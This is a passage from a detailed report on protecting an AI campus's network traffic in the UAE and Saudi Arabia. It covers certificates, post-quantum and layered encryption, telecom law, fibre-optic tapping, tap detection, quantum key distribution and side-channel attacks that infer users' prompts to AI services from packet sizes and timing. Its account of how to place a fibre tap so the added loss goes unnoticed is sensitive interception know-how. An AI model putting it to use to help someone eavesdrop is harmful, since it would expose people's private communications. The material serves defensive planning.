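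Mozilla had been more trusting in 2009, when it admitted the Chinese state certificate authority CNNIC. Six years later, an authority that CNNIC had approved issued false certificates for several Google domains, as EFF recounts. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson, who confirmed the DarkMatter decision, compared admitting an authority to guaranteeing someone else's loan, and thought this test would have kept CNNIC out. DarkMatter complained of discrimination, and had some support for the complaint because Mozilla had considered dropping the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera in 2013 over accusations that it helped governments spy, but kept it. Mozilla offered DarkMatter a smaller role under an established authority, which would hold the private keys and check who owned each domain.

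### Logs, pinning and private authorities

A false certificate is much harder to hide than it was in 2010. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have required proof that a new certificate is in public logs, and Firefox followed in 2025. Anyone can search these logs. If an authority issued a certificate for a tenant's domain without permission, the tenant could find it, usually within a day, and demand that the authority revoke it. The logs don't stop the attack in the first hours, and they help only a tenant that watches them. Programs other than browsers often don't check them.

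A carrier could also try to obtain a certificate through an authority's normal process. Many authorities issue one automatically after they connect to a website and find a code the applicant has placed there. If the website's server is in Abu Dhabi and Etisalat carries all its traffic, Etisalat could answer the check itself. Authorities now repeat the check from several parts of the world to catch a local diversion, but all those connections would still pass through Etisalat. The certificate would appear in the logs. A tenant can also publish an instruction in its domain records for authorities to accept applications only from its own account, and keep those records on servers outside the UAE.

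Pinning removes an app's dependence on public certificate authorities. The developer specifies in the app which key to expect, or which single authority may certify it, and the app rejects every other certificate. OpenAI could do this in its phone app, so that a certificate from a compromised authority would be useless against that app's users. But if the developer loses the pinned key, the app stops working until users update it. Partly for this reason, browser makers stopped letting websites pin their own keys, so pinning doesn't help the pharmacist who uses a browser.

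For traffic between its own machines, the tenant can run a private certificate authority instead of relying on a public one, and configure its servers and gateways to accept only certificates it issues. A certificate that Etisalat or DarkMatter obtained from a public authority would then have no effect on the transfer to Virginia. Both ends present certificates, so an attacker can't pose as an administrator's laptop either. The private authority's key becomes the most valuable secret in the system, so the tenant should keep it offline and outside the host state.

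### Recording now, decrypting later

A large enough quantum computer could recover the secret numbers in Diffie–Hellman and its elliptic-curve version, which the two ends of a connection use to agree on a key. Someone who had recorded a session, including the messages at its start, could then work out the key and read the rest. The encryption of the file is much less at risk, because AES, the usual cipher, remains strong with 256-bit keys.

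An eavesdropper who selects traffic by address and date would not need much storage. The encrypted checkpoint would fit on one large hard drive.

No such quantum computer exists, but the estimated requirements have fallen fast. In 2012, researchers thought that breaking a standard 2,048-bit key in RSA, another widely used system, would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google's 2025 estimate was below a million, according to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026). In spring 2026, the quantum computing company Oratomic estimated that breaking a common elliptic curve would take only about 10,000 qubits on a machine built from neutral atoms. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds. Membrey cites a survey in which experts' average estimate of the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years was between 28% and 49%. Membrey's employer, ExpressVPN,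 builds post-quantum encryption into its product, but others are working to similar dates. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, has brought its deadline for replacing the vulnerable methods forward to 2029.

The risk to a tenant from traffic recorded today depends on how long the data in it stays valuable. An administrator's password, for example, is harmless once the tenant has changed it. Post-quantum encryption matters most for data that adversaries will still want in three to ten years, according to Goldberg and Voci (2026), in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*. Most model weights are probably near the bottom of that range. A thief who decrypted today's weights in 2032 would have a model several generations old, although it might still reveal something about its developer's methods. A ministry's questions to a model about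 its negotiating position could embarrass it for longer. Medical records and the names of informants can stay sensitive for a lifetime, and a Gulf hospital that adapts a model with its patients' records sends this kind of data.

The replacement for key agreement is post-quantum key exchange. Most web connections use a hybrid that combines an elliptic curve with a newer method, ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. Goldberg and Voci report that by June 2026 it protected more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare. The pharmacist's question may well have this protection already, if the AI service has turned it on.

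Links between sites are further behind in adopting post-quantum encryption. Makers of IPsec equipment introduced their own incompatible methods, which delayed adoption by years. Cloudflare made a post-quantum version of its IPsec service generally available in April 2026 and confirmed that it works with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still classes routers, firewalls and switches as "transitioning", meaning that post-quantum versions aren't yet widely available. A tenant's bulk transfers may therefore have weaker protection at the IPsec layer than an ordinary customer's prompt has in the browser. In the Virginia example, post-quantum TLS inside the tunnel would provide the missing protection.

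On a fixed link, the tenant can also generate a random key, send it by courier and load it into the devices at both ends. MACsec can start from such a key, and IPsec can mix one into its normal key agreement. The key is never exchanged over the cable, so an attacker with a quantum computer could not calculate it from a recorded exchange. Anyone who copied the key in transit or from one of the devices might still be able to decrypt old recordings of MACsec traffic, so the tenant has to guard it and change it regularly.

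The US government is pressing for a faster change. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most sensitive federal civilian systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order doesn't bind G42 or Etisalat, but it will probably affect the campus because American suppliers that want federal contracts will need compliant products.

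Signatures are less urgent because nobody can forge an identity in a session that has already ended. Once a quantum computer exists, though, its owner could forge the certificates and software updates that a campus relies on. Cloudflare therefore advises organisations to replace long-lived keys first, and to turn off the old methods so that an attacker can't force a connection back to them. A tenant can switch sooner than a public website, which has to keep serving old browsers, because the tenant controls both ends of its own links.

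ML-KEM may turn out to be weaker than its designers hoped. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by unreleased versions of its Claude model, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Eddy (2026) names the two standards in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack weakens them only slightly and poses no practical risk today. It beats earlier methods only on versions of the standards far larger than those in use. The MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai also said it wouldn't threaten today's encryption, according to Constantin (2026) in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*.

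Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to adopt the new encryption "immediately". Membrey sees no contradiction in this, since the old methods are certain to fail against a large quantum computer, while the new ones are only less certain to hold. Membrey also advises against relying on the new encryption alone. The usual hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, follows that advice, but it helps mainly if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would break the elliptic curve and leave only ML-KEM, a weakness that a key sent by courier doesn't have.

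### Two independent layers

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme already lets US agencies use commercial equipment to send classified data between two sites over the public internet, if they encrypt everything twice. According to Dunker and Green, in *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, the guiding idea is that commercial products can protect classified information when agencies configure and layer them properly. The inner and outer devices must be "diverse", though both may use IPsec.

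Diversity among the layers matters more than their number. If an attacker has a one in twenty chance of breaking each product, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance of breaking both is one in four hundred. If both products contain the same faulty software library, the chance of breaking both is one in twenty. Sharing an administrator or certificate authority would weaken the protection in a similar way.

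TLS inside IPsec comes close to this design if the two layers use different software and keys, and different people manage them. At Stargate UAE, where Cisco supplies the network, a tenant that wanted diverse layers would buy at least one of them from another company. The second layer adds cost and uses some capacity. For weights and checkpoints, the expense would be small compared with the cost of training the model, but for public web data it may not be worth it.

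### Where encryption fails

Some carriers that sell encrypted circuits let customers create their own keys through a separate login. The carrier's device still has to hold those keys in memory while encrypting traffic, and the carrier could use a software update to read them. Such a service can add a barrier against a third state that taps the cable, but the tenant shouldn't count it as protection against Etisalat.

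A tenant's own encryptor can fail too. In December 2015 the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Someone had changed a constant in the random-number generator, so anyone who knew a matching secret could predict the keys. The traffic looked normal, and configuring the firewalls correctly did not protect customers. A second layer of encryption from another manufacturer would have kept their data secret.

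Even perfect encryption between sites protects data only until it reaches the machines that use it. A model normally needs an unencrypted prompt to produce an answer, and the servers that run it are in a building that G42 probably owns. Someone with administrator access, or with access to the unencrypted network behind the gateway, can read the data without tapping the cable. Encryption also doesn't keep data from the company at the other end. If a Gulf ministry's contractor stores the model's answers on an insecure laptop, encrypting the link doesn't protect them there.

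### Permission to use an encryptor

The tenant also needs the host state's permission for much of this equipment. Under Article 42 of the UAE's telecom law, an IPsec gateway needs the regulator's approval, as an ordinary router does, although the law doesn't mention encryption. The regulator's other rules could require more.

Under Article 73 of the same law, as published by the UAE government, someone who knowingly uses unapproved equipment to connect to a network faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 million dirhams, or both. Article 74 sets a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams for refusing to let officials inspect equipment or enter the premises. Article 74 doesn't mention encryption keys, so a tenant could choose devices that erase their keys when someone opens the case. Article 76 provides for confiscating equipment used in breach of the rules, and a court can order it destroyed.

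Importing telecom devices also requires a customs permit, according to Ata's *UAE regulator clarifies rules on telecom imports, customs permits required*. *Dealer Certificate UAE 2026*, a form from the Emirati regulator TDRA, limits each equipment approval to the hardware and software versions the applicant submitted. The regulator can change or cancel an approval at any time, for any reason it thinks necessary. Under a strict reading, even a security patch could take an encryptor outside its approval. The regulator probably doesn't enforce this for every patch, but a switch to post-quantum software is a larger change, and a tenant would be wise to ask the regulator first.

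TLS is less exposed to these rules because it is software on a server, and the law's definition of telecom equipment doesn't clearly cover such software. If the regulator withdrew approval for a tenant's gateways, TLS could still keep the checkpoint unreadable on its way to Virginia, but Etisalat would see which storage server sent it and which received it.

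## Dedicated links and physical taps

A tenant can also limit what the carrier sees by paying for dedicated capacity. The more of the link the tenant controls, the less of the carrier's equipment its traffic passes through. But even a cable the tenant owns has to cross Emirati or Saudi land to reach the campus.

### From shared internet to an owned cable

| Option | Carrier equipment that still handles the signal | Who can enter the rooms and ducts | If a fibre breaks |
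|---|---|---|---|
| Shared internet service | Routers, switches and optical equipment | The carrier's staff and contractors | Routers find another path, often within seconds |
| Carrier-run private circuit | Switches and optical equipment | The same people | The carrier moves the circuit |
| Leased wavelength | Transponders, optical switches and amplifiers | The same people | The link stays down unless the tenant pays for a second path |
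| Dark fibre | Splices and patch panels | The same people, and the tenant's technicians by appointment | The tenant switches to a second fibre, if it leased one |
| Owned fibre pair | The power feed and seabed amplifiers | The landing party on shore, and the owner's staff with an escort | A break usually takes down every pair in the cable |
| Owned cable | The land fibre and the station building | The landing party on shore | The owner has to find a repair ship |
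| Satellite | None | The tenant at the dish, the satellite operator at its ground station | Nothing changes, but the link is slow |

A carrier-run private circuit is private in the sense that other customers can't reach it. The carrier labels the tenant's traffic and keeps it separate from theirs. This separation exists only in the settings of shared switches, so anyone who can change those settings can also copy the traffic.

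A leased wavelength bypasses those switches, and an engineer has to work at the exchange to copy its traffic. The carrier can still move the wavelength to another fibre remotely. The *Reference Offer* (2024) from center3, stc's cable arm, covers circuits of this general kind between landing stations. Its monthly availability target is 99.5% for an unprotected circuit, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in thirty days, and 99.9% for a circuit with a second route, which allows 43 minutes. A company that fills a building with AI chips could easily afford the yearly list price for 100 gigabits per second, which is about $319,000 to the western group of countries, including Italy and France, and about $505,000 to a neighbouring Gulf state.

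The conditions matter more to a tenant than the price. Only other licensed operators can buy under this offer, so a foreign AI company would have to buy through one of them. center3 promises to keep the customer's information confidential except where Saudi law requires disclosure, and it isn't liable for failures caused by "actions of governmental entities". The land connection from the station to the customer costs extra.

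With dark fibre, the tenant chooses the lasers and holds any encryption keys, and the carrier supplies little more than the fibre. But only about one ten-thousandth of the light gets through 200 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to the east coast, so the tenant needs amplifiers along the route. These would normally stand in the carrier's roadside huts and run on the carrier's electricity. Dark fibre also makes eavesdropping slightly easier, because all the traffic on it belongs to the tenant and doesn't have to be separated from other customers' traffic.

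center3 sells dark fibre on its submarine cables too, in whole, half and quarter pairs. Half a pair could be a single fibre, but a quarter can't be a separate piece of glass. It is presumably a share of the wavelengths, so the buyer would have the fibre in common with other customers, and someone would have to run the equipment that combines their signals.

The owner of a whole fibre pair controls the equipment at both ends, while the owner of a whole cable also chooses the seabed route and which countries to avoid. On shore, both owners depend on the landing party's building and on land fibre.

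A tenant can put a satellite dish on the campus roof, protected by its own guards. The signal avoids the ducts, but the satellite's beam covers many square kilometres, and anyone in that area can record it. The state also keeps some control over the link, because Article 50 of the UAE's telecom law requires a spectrum licence for any wireless transmitting station.

### What counts as a private network

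A tenant that wants to keep the carrier out of its duct would have to lay its own fibre. The UAE permits private networks but defines them narrowly. In the UAE government's translation of Article 1, such a network operates strictly for one entity, or for several "under a single ownership", to serve their own needs. The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's translation refers to persons with "a common ownership". A fibre between two OpenAI buildings that carried only OpenAI's files would seem to fit. A fibre that served OpenAI, Oracle and G42 together probably wouldn't, since the three have different owners. It's also unclear whether a network that carries paying customers' prompts serves the tenant's needs or the customers'.

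Article 37(1) leaves the rules on building and running private networks to the implementing regulations and to the regulator's decisions. The regulator can therefore widen or narrow the option of a private network without a new law.

The owner of a private network also has weaker rights over land than a carrier. Under Article 58, anyone whose work would interfere with a carrier's lines, including a campus tenant digging up the road outside, must notify the carrier and wait for its representative to arrive. Article 56 allows regulations that let carriers enter private land and buildings to install their own cables, so Etisalat could gain a right to enter the campus.

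TDRA's *National Framework for Private Mobile Networks (IMT) in the UAE* (2026), a consultation paper from April, suggests how the regulator thinks about dedicated links. It would bar private mobile networks from connecting to a public network, an international carrier or another private network. It would also ban tunnels that reach the public network indirectly, and cross-border links that lead to it. The draft covers radio, so it wouldn't bind a tenant's fibre. If the regulator took the same approach to fibre, a tenant could join two halls in Abu Dhabi but couldn't extend the network to an international carrier's cable at Kalba.

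Article 1 of the Saudi telecom law, in the translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, confines a private network to specific users in certain areas, with no link to a public network. The article doesn't mention ownership, so Humain and a foreign tenant could share a private network more easily than in the UAE. The regulator can still require a licence or registration under Article 5(2)(c).

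Article 5(3) lets the regulator approve links between private and public networks, but a network with such a link no longer meets the definition of a private network. The safest design would keep the fibre between sites physically separate from the gateway that serves customers over the internet. Humain would also need a licence if it rented spare fibre to stc, because Article 5(1)(b) covers infrastructure services for public networks.

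Under Article 18(2), a property owner needs a justified legal reason to refuse entry to a licensed carrier that comes to install equipment for someone on the premises, and may not charge the carrier.

### Who lands the cloud companies' cables

No cloud company appears to own a landing station or be the licensed landing party in either country. Meta comes closest to having its own route. Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025) says the company led the 2Africa consortium, managed the project and worked with local partners on landings and regulatory approvals. In the UAE the local partner is Etisalat, which builds and maintains the landing infrastructure, according to Zawya. The cable ends at Etisalat's data centre, which e& (2026) calls carrier neutral, meaning other carriers can connect there.

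In Saudi Arabia, center3 both belongs to the consortium and operates landing stations. center3 and Meta jointly announced the first two Saudi landings, at Jeddah and Yanbu, with two more planned at Duba and Al Khobar.

Google's planned Raman cable would connect Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Djibouti, Oman and India, according to *The Blue and Raman Cable Systems Stand Out* (Brodsky, 2021). Google doesn't seem to have named a Saudi landing party. *The Gulf's AI boom* (Hancock, 2026) reports that attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement have effectively stopped cable construction in the Red Sea since 2024, including Google's and Meta's.

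The situation on land is similar. S&P Global (2025) lists network locations for Google and Amazon in Dubai and Fujairah, and notes that Amazon opened its UAE cloud region in leased space. A network location can be a few racks in someone else's building, so having one doesn't mean that either company owns the fibre leading to it.

### How someone copies light

The simplest physical tap is a splitter, a small glass component that divides the light in one fibre between two. Someone could fit one at the patch panel where a tenant's fibre leaves the campus and divert, for example, 1% of the light.

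Engineers measure such losses in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio. The line keeps 99% of its light, and 10 × log₁₀(0.99) is −0.044, so it loses about 0.04 decibels. The copy gets 1% of the light, and 10 × log₁₀(0.01) is −20, so it is 20 decibels weaker than the original.

Ordinary fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so the splitter adds as much loss as 220 metres of extra cable. Unplugging and reconnecting a connector can change the loss by several times that amount. Many transponders report received power only to the nearest tenth of a decibel, and amplifiers further along may automatically restore the signal to its usual level. A real splitter loses a little more than the ideal figure, mainly at its own joints, but the total can still be mistaken for the loss from a dusty connector.

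A weak copy of the signal can still be good enough to decode. A wavelength typically leaves the transmitter with about 1 milliwatt of power, so a tap that diverts 1 percent of the light gives the eavesdropper 10 microwatts. Amplifying the copy adds noise equivalent to roughly 5 nanowatts at the amplifier's input. The signal is then about 2,000 times stronger than the noise, and a common type of 400-gigabit signal needs a ratio of only about 200.

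The same tap works much worse after 80 kilometres. By then the line carries 25 microwatts, so a 1% tap collects only a quarter of a microwatt and the ratio falls to 50. The eavesdropper could take 10% instead and get a usable copy, but the line would lose 0.46 decibels, which a careful operator might notice. The best places for a tap are therefore the campus's own patch panel and the output of an amplifier.

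Fitting a splitter normally interrupts the link for a moment, which is easier to spot than the lost light. A carrier could fit one during planned maintenance, or before handing over the fibre, so that the tenant's first measurement already included the loss. The carrier may not need a splitter, because many optical amplifiers already send about 1% of the light to a monitoring socket on the front panel, and plugging a cable into that socket adds no loss to the line.

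An eavesdropper can tap a fibre without breaking it by bending it tightly, so that some of the light leaks through the side. Technicians use clip-on devices that work this way to check whether a fibre is live. The eavesdropper must first strip the cable down to the thin coated fibre, and usually catches only part of the light that escapes. Manufacturers also sell fibre that leaks much less when bent.

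The seabed is the hardest place to tap a cable. In the 1970s, American submarines recorded traffic on a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk by clamping a device around it, which worked because the cable was copper and gave off a magnetic field. Fibre gives off almost no signal, so someone would have to open the cable, keep the water out, work around a conductor at thousands of volts and then send the data home. One fibre pair of the SING cable could deliver 8 petabytes an hour at the capacity MEA Tech Watch reports. Tapping the same light would be easier at a landing station, which has electricity, floor space and a fast connection inland.

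### What states have tapped

The public record supports this preference for tapping cables on land. In June 2013 The Guardian described Tempora, a programme run by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. GCHQ had attached probes to fibre-optic cables where they came ashore in Britain, under secret agreements with companies that the documents called "intercept partners". By 2012 it had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 at once. It kept content for three days and metadata for thirty, and discarded bulky traffic of little interest, such as film downloads.

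The British government has neither confirmed nor denied that Tempora exists. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled that Britain's earlier rules for bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the warrants.

In June 2014 The Register reported that GCHQ had a station, codenamed Circuit, at Seeb on Oman's northern coast, which tapped cables passing through the Strait of Hormuz. It was one of three British sites in the country. Neither government appears to have confirmed the report, which rests on leaked material. Seeb is just outside Muscat, where the SING cable is due to land, and the SONIC overland route also leads to Oman. A tenant that chose these routes to avoid Hormuz or the Red Sea would send its traffic through a country where Britain has reportedly tapped cables, presumably with Oman's consent.

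American carriers have also housed taps. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that splitters in the company's San Francisco building copied traffic into a room he linked to the NSA. The splitters were on AT&T's connections with other networks, so the traffic of people who had never been its customers was exposed too.

Reserving a link for one customer doesn't stop someone with access to the fibre from copying its traffic. The most relevant case for an AI tenant dates from October 2013, when the Washington Post reported that GCHQ and the NSA were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's, at points outside the United States. Much of that traffic was unencrypted because the companies had treated the links as internal. Google had already begun encrypting its links and sped up the work.

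### Can a tenant notice a tap?

A tenant that operates its own equipment can record the received signal power and set an alarm for changes. This detects a crude tap or a brief interruption overnight. A drop of 0.04 decibels is too small to distinguish from daily variations, and an alarm sensitive enough to detect it would go off constantly.

Reflectometry gives more detail by sending short pulses of light into the fibre and timing the faint light scattered back, which shows how much light is lost at each point. In *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring*, Abdelli and colleagues (2022) trained software to recognise cuts, taps and other faults in such measurements. Its F1 score for detecting anomalies, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, was 96.86%. It then identified the type of fault correctly 98.2% of the time and located it with an average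 error of 19 centimetres.

Those results come from experiments on known types of fault, and a splitter chosen to resemble a good splice would be harder to detect. Field instruments commonly don't report steps in signal level smaller than about 0.05 decibels. Their pulses also don't normally pass through ordinary amplifiers, so a tenant would need an instrument for each stretch of fiber between amplifier huts. On a leased wavelength, only the carrier can run these tests, and the carrier is also the party most likely to have installed a tap.

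Polarisation sensing is a way to detect handling of a cable. Bending or squeezing a fibre changes the direction in which its light vibrates, and modern transponders already track this to decode the signal. The method can be very sensitive. In *Optical polarization–based seismic and water wave sensing on transoceanic cables*, Zhan and colleagues (2021) used the regular data channels of a 10,000-kilometre cable between California and Chile to detect earthquakes and ocean swell.

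Traffic shakes cables beside Emirati motorways all day, which makes it difficult to tell an intruder from a lorry. Sadighi and colleagues (2024) trained software to distinguish eavesdropping from other disturbances by changes in polarisation (*Machine Learning-Based Polarization Signature Analysis for Detection and Categorization of Eavesdropping and Harmful Events*). Even a good classifier has only a short time to work, because the disturbance ends when the intruder lets go of the cable. Detection is also harder inside an exchange, where technicians touch the fibres every day for legitimate reasons.

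Physical protection works best over short distances. The US government allows unencrypted classified data on cables inside approved buildings if the cables run through sealed or alarmed conduit and staff inspect them regularly. A tenant could protect cables between halls on one campus in a similar way, with its own cameras and its own locks on the patch panels. Along the road to Fujairah, the carrier's crews would open the manholes, and the patrols would answer to the carrier or the state.

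Detection is therefore most useful against a third state or a bribed contractor, who has to disturb a working link. It does little against a carrier that installs the tap before service starts, so a tenant should encrypt as though someone were already copying the traffic on every fibre outside its campus.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is meant to use the laws of physics to reveal eavesdropping on a link. In the best-known scheme, the sender transmits single particles of light, each polarised in one of two ways picked at random, and the receiver also picks at random how to measure each one. They then compare their choices openly and keep only the bits for which the choices matched. An eavesdropper who measures every particle guesses wrong half the time, and half of those wrong guesses produce an error at the receiver, so about a quarter of the kept bits are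 wrong. If the sender and receiver compare 100 of the kept bits, the chance of seeing no error is 0.75¹⁰⁰, about one in three trillion.

An eavesdropper who measures 1% of the particles causes errors in 0.25% of the bits, which is below the equipment's normal error rate. QKD handles this better than a power alarm does because the two ends assume that an eavesdropper caused all the errors, estimate how much the eavesdropper could know, and shorten the key until that knowledge is useless.

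Supporters value quantum key distribution because nobody can record the key exchange today and break it with a better computer later. It can also cover the distance from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah. *Experimental Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution Over 1000 km Fiber Distance* (Liu et al., 2023) reports about 47,000 bits of key per second over 202 kilometres of fibre, enough for some 180 new 256-bit keys. At 1,002 kilometres the rate was 0.0034 bits per second, so a single key would take 21 hours.

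The NSA doesn't recommend quantum key distribution (QKD) for the American systems it oversees, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2020 that it didn't endorse the technology for government or military use. In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies concluded in a joint paper that QKD suited only niche uses and that post-quantum encryption should take priority.

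One of their objections is that QKD doesn't prove who is at the other end. Unless the two ends authenticate each other with a key shared in advance or digital signatures, a carrier could pose as each end to the other, just as it could with classical key agreement. Real devices also fall short of the theory. In 2010, researchers used bright light to take control of the detectors in two commercial systems and showed that an eavesdropper could learn the key without causing the expected errors.

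Distance is a bigger obstacle for a Gulf campus, because ordinary amplifiers destroy the quantum signal. A route to Mumbai or Marseille would need a chain of relay stations, and in today's networks each relay usually holds the key in readable form. On land, those stations would probably be in the carriers' exchanges, where the tenant least wants a readable key. A satellite can carry keys across an ocean, but the tenant usually has to trust the satellite.

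QKD also protects only the key exchange. The tenant's files still travel as ordinary encrypted light, which someone with access to the duct can copy without disturbing the quantum signal. That person can also stop the supply of keys by bending the fibre, because the system discards keys when errors rise too far. The tenant then has to halt its traffic or use keys from another source, such as a courier, who could have supplied enough keys for years without QKD.

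## What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption makes a copied signal unreadable, but the copy still shows how much data passed, when, in which direction and usually between which addresses. Traffic analysis draws conclusions from these facts without decrypting anything. Researchers have used it to guess what someone is asking an AI model about, and sometimes to recover parts of the answer almost word for word. Their experiments cover single conversations, so claims about what a carrier could infer about a whole campus are more speculative.

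### Why length survives encryption

The ciphers that TLS normally uses turn each byte of text into one byte of ciphertext, then add a fixed number of bytes, such as the check value that detects tampering. An encrypted record is thus longer than its text by the same amount each time, and a service can hide the text's length only by sending extra bytes. Encryption takes so little time that a packet leaves almost as soon as the program produces it.

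This matters more for AI services than for most websites, because a model generates its answer one token at a time and many services send each token immediately. Suppose the answer to the pharmacist in Mumbai begins "Do not take these two drugs together." In this example, each word and any space before it form one token, and every record carries 120 bytes of fixed overhead.

| Token | Do | not | take | these | two | drugs | together | . |
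|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record length in bytes | 122 | 124 | 125 | 126 | 124 | 126 | 129 | 121 |
| Length minus 120 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The carrier sees only the middle row. It can learn the figure of 120 by opening its own account with the service and comparing the answers with the packets that carry them. The final 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, since even the word "a" comes with a space. But "Do not give these two girls medicine." has the same lengths, so the carrier also needs a way to judge which sentence is more likely.

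### The attacks of 2024

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to turn a list of token lengths into the opening sentence of an answer, and another to infer each later sentence using the previous one as context. They trained the models on GPT-4 answers because AI assistants repeat stock phrases that are easy to recognise.

On 10,000 test answers, the attack identified the subject of 55% of opening sentences and closely reconstructed 29%. It identified the subject of whole answers 38% of the time. In live traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for opening sentences ranged from 18% to 53%, and was lowest where OpenAI sent tokens in pairs. The test for a correct subject was lenient enough to accept a guess that certain foods help with "weight loss and inflammation" when the real answer said "mental focus and productivity".

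Most of the services Weiss and colleagues examined were vulnerable. Cloudflare, which also runs AI models for customers, described its response in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. It began adding a string of random length to each piece of the answer, so the subtraction in the table no longer gives the piece's true length.

An observer can also learn from the timing of packets. Many services speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. If the text is predictable, the large model accepts several tokens at once. Less predictable text comes out more slowly, so packet timing depends on what the model is writing.

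Carlini and Nasr (*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, 2024) tested whether this rhythm could distinguish requests for medical advice from requests for programming help. On open-source systems using five such techniques, they were right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after observing ten messages. On ChatGPT's website, using packet sizes as well, they were right about 80% of the time after one message, compared with 50% for guessing. They also correctly identified the language of an answer, from ten possibilities, about half the time.

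The timing patterns can go out of date, so a carrier would have to keep collecting new examples. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, while attacks on Claude still worked. Carlini and Nasr also recovered secret numbers from users' prompts on an open-source system, but only by adding their own questions to the prompt, which a carrier can't do inside an encrypted session.

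Speculative decoding also makes packet sizes harder to hide. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that packet size closely follows the number of tokens accepted in each step, so disguising the length of each token isn't enough. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, when the model's randomness was set low, the attack correctly identified more than 75% of the time which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a higher setting, accuracy against one of the four speculative decoding techniques fell to 24%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

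### Looking for one topic

Identifying everyone who asks about a particular subject may be enough for a security agency, even without the text. McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tested whether this is possible on 28 models, using the legality of money laundering as the subject. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to every model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the subject from the sizes and timing of the encrypted records, and tested it on wordings left out of the training.

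The attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The measure accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. Google's and Amazon's models were among the hardest to attack, with scores of 71% to 84%. Microsoft's own account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives a state attacker at an internet provider as an example of who could do this, and a state-owned carrier is in that position.

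McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the attack could find a fifth of those conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is very uncertain because their published figures imply a test set with only about 2,340 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

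Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when the topic is rare. In the test of GPT-4o mini, as hosted by Microsoft, one setting of the software found 20% of the relevant conversations and wrongly flagged about 0.13% of the others. If a carrier used that setting to monitor a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering, it would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag about 1,300, so only 1.5% of its alarms would be right. If there were 10,000 conversations about money laundering instead of 100, it would correctly flag 2,000 with the same number of false alarms, and 61% of its alarms would be right.

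A carrier can improve on this by watching the same customer for longer. If the errors are independent, someone who has 100 innocent conversations in a month has about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm, but less than a 1% chance of two. Someone who asks about the subject ten times would set off two alarms on average. The state might also accept a list of 1,300 people if it could narrow it down with other records. Most people on that list would have done nothing to attract its attention.

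McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but several other providers refused or didn't reply. OpenAI's fix adds random characters to each piece of a streamed answer. It is on by default, but *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, says developers can turn it off to save bandwidth "if you trust the network links". Leaving it on is the safer choice for developers whose users connect through Etisalat.

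In tests on Microsoft's service, this kind of padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk. Even a small drop can matter, because a slight rise in false alarms can ruin a search for a rare subject. But Microsoft was judging its own fix, and an attacker with more training data would probably do better.

### Newer attacks

Padding by the company that runs the model may not protect people who reach it through another company's app. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying AI models and found thorough protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. When another company builds its own chatbot on a vendor's model, the vendor's padding covers the connection to that company's server, but the server often forwards the answer to the user one token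 at a time, without padding.

Zhang and colleagues tested a chatbot of this kind built on GPT. They correctly identified which of ten subjects a conversation covered 92% of the time for medical questions and 89% for legal ones. The questions followed fixed templates, which made the task easier than with ordinary conversations. In a more elaborate attack, they repeatedly refined their guesses and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. If a Gulf hospital built a chatbot for patients on a model at the campus, the carrier might learn more from the patients' own connections than from the hospital's link to the campus.

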